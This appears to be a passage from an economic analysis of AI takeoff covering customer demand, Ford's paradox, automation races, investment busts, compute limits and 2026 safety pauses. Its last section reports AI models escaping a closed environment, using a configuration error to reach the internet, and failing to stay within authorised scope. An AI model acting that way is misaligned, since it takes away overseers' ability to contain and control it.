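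Customer demand can slow research as well as fund it. When customers want more computing than a developer has, the developer gives up revenue for each chip it uses for experiments. Competition between developers for scarce chips also makes research more expensive. Anthropic has already had to rent some of its computing on expensive short-term contracts.

### When takeoff would detach from customers

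Progress could outrun customer demand for long only if r were well above one with chips held fixed, AI did nearly all the research, and the experiments fit on chips the developer already controlled. Data could be another obstacle. AI can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but in fields such as biology it may have to wait for slow, expensive real-world tests.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without producing much that customers want to buy. Research progress would then no longer track sales, but this would not be a full takeoff by Davidson's measure unless the gains spread to the rest of cognitive work.

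A developer that needed no growth in outside funding would still have to pay for staff, electricity and rented chips. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its reserves after its share sale were roughly $210 billion. At that rate it could operate for about three years without any customers, though its contracts commit it to larger payments later. In the earlier illustration, progress becomes ten times as fast in 1.7 years if r is 1.89, well before the money runs out. If r is 1.07, this takes 12.5 years, so the developer would need customers or new investors long before then.

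Even in the faster case, a developer would have only limited independence from investors, because they supplied its reserves in the hope of future sales. If experiments needed many more chips, the developer might use its research results to persuade investors to fund them before customers had paid for any of the new AI. Takeoff would then no longer depend on current demand, but it would still depend on investors' expectations. If investors refused, research could keep accelerating only while the existing chips could support the necessary experiments.

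## What could stop the spending: lost incomes, losses and physical limits

Investors might stop funding AI because its customers had lost their incomes or because earlier investments had lost money. Even if investors wanted to spend more, builders might not be able to construct data centres fast enough to use the money.

Davidson starts takeoff at the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks. A stall in spending before that point delays takeoff, and a later one makes takeoff longer. Either can leave an investment overhang, so that progress jumps when the money returns.

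### Ford's paradox

Martin Ford ran a software company during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. He wondered how an economy that depends on consumer spending could work if machines kept replacing the workers who do most of the spending. Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, set out an argument that he developed further in *Rise of the Robots* (2015):

1. Machines will be able to do many ordinary jobs well before they match the full range of human intelligence, because most jobs don't need that range.
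2. Many of the people who lose those jobs will not find others.
3. Jobs are the main way people get money to spend, so consumer demand will fall.
4. Businesses invest only when they expect future demand, so they will stop paying for better machines.

Ford called this the technology paradox. Automation would remove the reason to invest in AI before anyone had built AI that could do everything people can. In the book's thought experiment, machines take perhaps 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary people's jobs. In *Humans need not apply*, a Christian Science Monitor article, Ford said there would eventually be "too few viable consumers to power a healthy economy".

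One reply is that machines use resources too, so they could replace people as a source of demand. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Ford answered that machines' use of resources is only intermediate consumption. When General Motors buys steel, the steel enters GDP only as part of a car that somebody buys. He is right about steel, but national accounts treat a robot or a data centre as investment, which counts towards GDP in its own right. Ford accepts that businesses invest, but says they do so because they expect to sell to consumers. Even if that is true, those consumers don't have to be wage earners.

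### Where the money goes when wages fall

What customers pay for goods and services becomes somebody's income. If automation cuts wages without cutting output, the owners of companies and machines receive the income that workers lose. Total demand then depends on what the owners do with that income.

Suppose an economy without a government or foreign trade produces $100 of output. Workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend half of theirs. Automation then moves 30 per cent of all income from workers to owners.

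| | Before automation | After, if investment rises | After, if investment stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $30 | $19 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $70 | $44 |
| Consumption | $77 | $63.50 | $40 |
| Investment | $23 | $36.50 | $23 |
| Total output | $100 | $100 | $63 |

If companies invest everything that people save, output stays at $100, and the extra $13.50 of investment could pay for AI. If they don't raise investment, sales fall, which lowers incomes and reduces sales again, until output settles at about $63. Ford's paradox therefore occurs only if owners save much of their new income and companies don't invest those savings.

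Owners of AI may well consume very little of the income it brings them. In the calibration of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), an extra dollar of income from owning AI adds only about 1.6 cents to consumption. The paper presents its numbers as inputs for testing the model, not as estimates of what has happened. It also reports that investment was strong in the first quarter of 2026, with American spending on data centres growing at more than 22 per cent a year.

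But a smaller group of rich buyers would want different things. Ford stresses that products such as phones are cheap and good because companies make them for hundreds of millions of people. Owners might buy more medical care or bigger houses, but they would not buy a hundred phones each. Losing the mass market would have been a serious threat to AI when video game players' spending funded graphics chips, but it is less serious now that data centres buy enough chips to support large-scale production on their own.

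Governments could also restore demand by taxing owners and paying people who have lost their jobs. In the example, returning the $30 to workers would bring consumption back to $77. Ford proposed taxing companies based on the wages they no longer paid, and paying people for activities such as education and community work. He worried that politics moves too slowly. American politicians were still arguing in 2009 about health-care problems they had tried to solve in 1993. But governments can act quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress approved about $2 trillion of pandemic relief within weeks.

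Falling prices would help as well. If a household's income halves and the prices of everything it buys also halve, it can buy as much as before. But automation does little to reduce the price of land, and it doesn't reduce existing debts, so a household with a mortgage could still struggle to make its payments.

Lost wages could also reduce investment, because workers' savings help to pay for it. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can do without those savings. Their model has three inputs to production: ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but can be bought and accumulated by investors like a machine. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to maintain and extend the system.

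In the example, owners save $20 before automation, so workers must provide $3 of a $23 investment. Afterwards, owners save $35 and can fund the same investment alone. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can bring breakaway closer even when it slightly reduces total output, if it moves enough income to people who save more. If automation cuts wages before that happens, it can reduce its own funding.

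This is a good answer to anyone who thinks investment must depend on wages. It doesn't fully answer Ford, because output in the model depends only on the inputs to production. The model therefore assumes that companies can always sell what they make, which Ford rejects.

### Why companies might automate too much

Companies have a reason to avoid mass layoffs that would ruin their own markets. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why competition can lead them to make those layoffs anyway.

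Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so a company saves $70 for each job it automates. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their lost income through new work or benefits. Each lost job therefore reduces the worker's income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35. If ten equal companies share the market, the one that automates the job loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its competitors lose the rest.

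Each further job is harder to automate. A company acting alone continues until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $66.50, which is its $70 saving minus its own lost sales. If the ten companies could agree to maximise their joint profit, they would stop at $35. Competition leads them to automate 1.9 times as many jobs. If fitting AI into a company's last and hardest job would cost $100, profit rises by about $1.20 per original job, compared with about $6.10 under the agreement. Workers and owners would both be better off if all the companies automated less, but each company gains by automating more whatever the others do.

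In the most destructive case, automation makes companies poorer than if none of them had automated. If AI costs $80 per job and is free to integrate, a company saves $20 by automating a job, but the industry loses $35 in sales. Every company still automates every job, because its own share of that loss is only $3.50. Once AI costs less than $65 per job, the saving exceeds the lost sales. This version of the trap therefore applies only when AI is slightly cheaper than people, though workers would still lose their wages if AI were cheaper.

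Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume at first that owners buy none of the industry's products. Letting owners spend more reduces the excess automation but doesn't generally eliminate it. A universal basic income doesn't change the number of jobs that companies automate, because it doesn't affect what they gain from automating one more. It does raise their sales, which is what matters for Ford's paradox. A tax of $31.50 on each automated job would make the ten companies automate the same number of jobs as they would have under their agreement. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, companies automate too little instead of too much.

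The model supports Ford's third premise but weakens his fourth. Demand falls, yet companies keep buying AI because each would do worse without it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes a stronger effect, in which falling demand reduces profit margins and companies respond by adopting AI faster. AI developers' revenue could therefore rise while consumer spending falls. This can't continue indefinitely, because companies that go bankrupt stop buying AI. Alphabet and Meta would also have less to spend on data centres, because companies would advertise less to consumers.

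### What has happened to jobs

So far, AI has not caused a general loss of wages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job displacement in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* reports a large gap among the youngest workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines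 are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

AI may not be the cause of the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates when the first results came out in 2025. The gap has kept growing since rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for exposure to rate increases or leave out technology companies. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences began before many people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

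A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. There is therefore fairly good evidence that companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and suggestive evidence that AI is the cause.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be far too small to produce Ford's paradox. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and earn less than average, and only some of them work in exposed occupations. Some companies have made larger cuts, but these are also small compared with the about 160 million Americans who have jobs. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025.

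If Ford's paradox occurs, it will probably lengthen takeoff rather than delay its start, because AI that can do 40 or 50 per cent of ordinary jobs has probably passed Davidson's 20 per cent threshold. The stall might also be temporary. If governments eventually replaced the lost incomes, companies could resume postponed AI projects, and an overhang would make the rest of takeoff sharper. In a very fast takeoff, the paradox might come too late to matter, because employers usually need years to reorganise their work.

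### When costs grow faster than returns

Investors could lose money even if everyone keeps their jobs. Martens (2024) made an early version of this argument in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Training costs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single leading model would cost about $60 billion to train in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. If five companies each built their own infrastructure, total AI investment would be $2.5 trillion in 2030 and $250 trillion in 2035.

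Martens puts these totals at 7 and 160 per cent of world output. The second figure is impossible, which is his point. The first is a mistake, because $2.5 trillion is 7 per cent of the world's total investment but only 1.7 per cent of the $143 trillion he forecasts for world output in 2030. By his own numbers, the economy could probably afford AI's growth until 2030 but not until 2035.

Martens also estimates how useful AI would have to be to repay the investment. If technology companies invest $1 trillion in AI and this raises productivity by 3 per cent in the other nine tenths of the economy, total output rises by 2.7 per cent. If the companies receive half of that gain, they need an economy of about $74 trillion to get their money back. The advanced economies' combined output was about $75 trillion. He therefore treats $1 trillion as a likely limit unless productivity grows faster.

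That estimate counts only one year of gains. If the equipment lasted five years and productivity stayed 3 per cent higher for that time, the companies could recover their money in an economy a fifth as large. However, they would probably keep less than the assumed half of the gain, since Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate suggests that users keep most of AI's value.

For 2026, the four largest technology companies already plan to spend nearly three quarters of Martens's $1 trillion. American productivity rose by 2.9 per cent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, close to the rate he thought necessary, but it grew at an annual rate of only 0.8 per cent in that quarter. One year of growth is also too little to show how much AI contributed.

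### What a bust would leave behind

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s shows that investors can lose heavily on a technology that succeeds. Companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many of these companies believed it was doubling every three or four months. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July, then the largest American bankruptcy.

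Much of the cable lay unused for years, but internet traffic kept growing. Other companies later bought capacity cheaply and used it for services such as online video. The crash did more lasting damage to suppliers. Lucent, which had inherited Bell Labs, cut tens of thousands of jobs and much of its research.

An AI bust would also leave usable equipment. If a data centre cost $10 billion to build and sold for $3 billion after a bankruptcy, the new owner could rent out its chips at a much lower price and still make a profit. Researchers and small companies might then get computing power they could not previously afford.

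Chips lose value much faster than cable, however. If new chips improve 1.4-fold each year, an old chip is still worth about 70 per cent of its price after one year and a little under 20 per cent after five. A short bust would therefore leave a lot of useful computing power, but after a long one the buildings and their power connections would be the most valuable remains. Martens writes that AI chips lose all their value in eight and a half months, but he appears to have mistaken a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in new chips for a 140 per cent yearly loss on old ones.

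Spending would probably not fall to zero. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could keep building with the cash from their older businesses if their shareholders allowed it. Developers that depend on outside investors, especially OpenAI, would be in more danger. Martens adds that governments want AI for military reasons. Governments might take over some of the funding after a bust, and progress would continue with less money from the market.

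How abrupt the recovery is depends on how quickly spending returns. In the earlier illustration, effective compute grows 15-fold a year during the boom and 4.2-fold a year if spending is frozen. Suppose a bust keeps spending on the largest training run at half its old level for three years, and spending then returns to that level within a year. Effective compute grows about 8.4-fold in the recovery year, still slower than during the boom. The recovery would be faster than the boom only if spending rose more than 3.6-fold in a single year. Chip makers that had cut their own investment, as Lucent did, would struggle to supply enough chips for that.

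A bust soon would therefore mostly delay takeoff, or lengthen it if it had already begun. It would make takeoff sharper only if investment recovered much faster than it usually does and chip factories had stayed open in the meantime.

### Limits to finance and construction

Even without a bust, spending can't keep growing at its recent rate. If the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure kept growing by about 50 per cent a year from the $755 billion forecast for 2026, it would reach about $3.8 trillion in 2030 and about $29 trillion in 2035. The 2035 figure would be 19 per cent of the world output and nearly three quarters of the investment that Martens forecasts for that year. Unless AI had made the world economy much larger by then, growth in spending would have to slow by the early 2030s.

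Construction limits could slow the spending sooner. A data centre needs electricity in one place, so the capacity of the local grid matters more than the world's total supply. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use a little under 3 per cent in 2030. But if the largest site needs one gigawatt today and that figure doubles every year, the largest site in five years will need 32 gigawatts, roughly the average demand of Great Britain. A developer can spread a training run over several sites, but each needs its own power supply, and new transmission lines can take a decade to build.

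Memory is another constraint. AI processors need stacks of fast memory chips beside them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of these, and a new factory takes years to build. AI developers and consumers now compete for the same supply. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply more to data centres.

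Long construction times also make investment riskier, because a company that must wait for a new power station has to predict its sales further ahead. As projects get larger, investors may demand better evidence of future revenue, so physical and financial limits can reinforce each other.

### How much slower compute growth would matter

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a software task that an AI system can complete half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while the computing power used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

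In their model, more computing helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more of the experiments that produce better algorithms. They derive this relationship:

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + q) × growth of computing

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same, and q is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when computing for experiments rises by 1 per cent. With the paper's estimates of 0.45 for e and 0.95 for q, each 1 per cent of extra computing lengthens the horizon by about 0.9 per cent. If computing grows half as fast, so does the horizon. When the model includes human researchers whose numbers keep growing, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

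To check the first part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A power law fitted well, although the gains appeared to level off slightly for the largest models. They acknowledge that two families are limited evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its spending on computing, which imply slower growth from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80 per cent success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the old trend suggests. If larger models gain less from each increase in computing, the delay even for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

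Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months before the slowdown and every 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings beyond the slowdown comes 14 months late, and one eight doublings beyond it comes 56 months late. Slower growth in computing would therefore lengthen takeoff more than it would delay its start.

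These dates already look too late. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 is about three months, less than half the seven months in the forecast. The faster pace also casts some doubt on the formula, because Epoch AI finds no matching acceleration in the computing used for the largest training runs. Something else, probably better post-training, seems to have lengthened horizons.

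Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing, rather than researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms, which rules out software-only acceleration. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects a smaller effect, because developers short of computing would put more money into algorithms. METR also thinks AI research will probably be substantially automated once AI can handle tasks that take people tens of hours. The seven-year delay is therefore best read as what would happen if AI could not help much with its own development.

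Physical limits are less likely than a loss of confidence to leave a large investment overhang, because spending can rise only as fast as companies build the missing factories and power stations.

### Pauses for safety

In 2026 developers also paused some of their work while demand was strong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

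OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

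Pauses this short hardly affect takeoff. Even if effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, it grows by less than 10 per cent in 11 days. Investors kept funding OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers could keep using the models already on sale.

A much longer pause could leave an overhang, because chip makers and algorithm researchers would keep working. If developers stopped large training runs for a year while the stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold and algorithms improved threefold, as in recent years, the first run afterwards could use about ten times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. Developers would have had an extra year to make their systems safer, but the next model might be a much bigger advance than any they had tested. They could reduce that risk by increasing the size of training runs gradually, though competition would push them to use all their chips at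 once.
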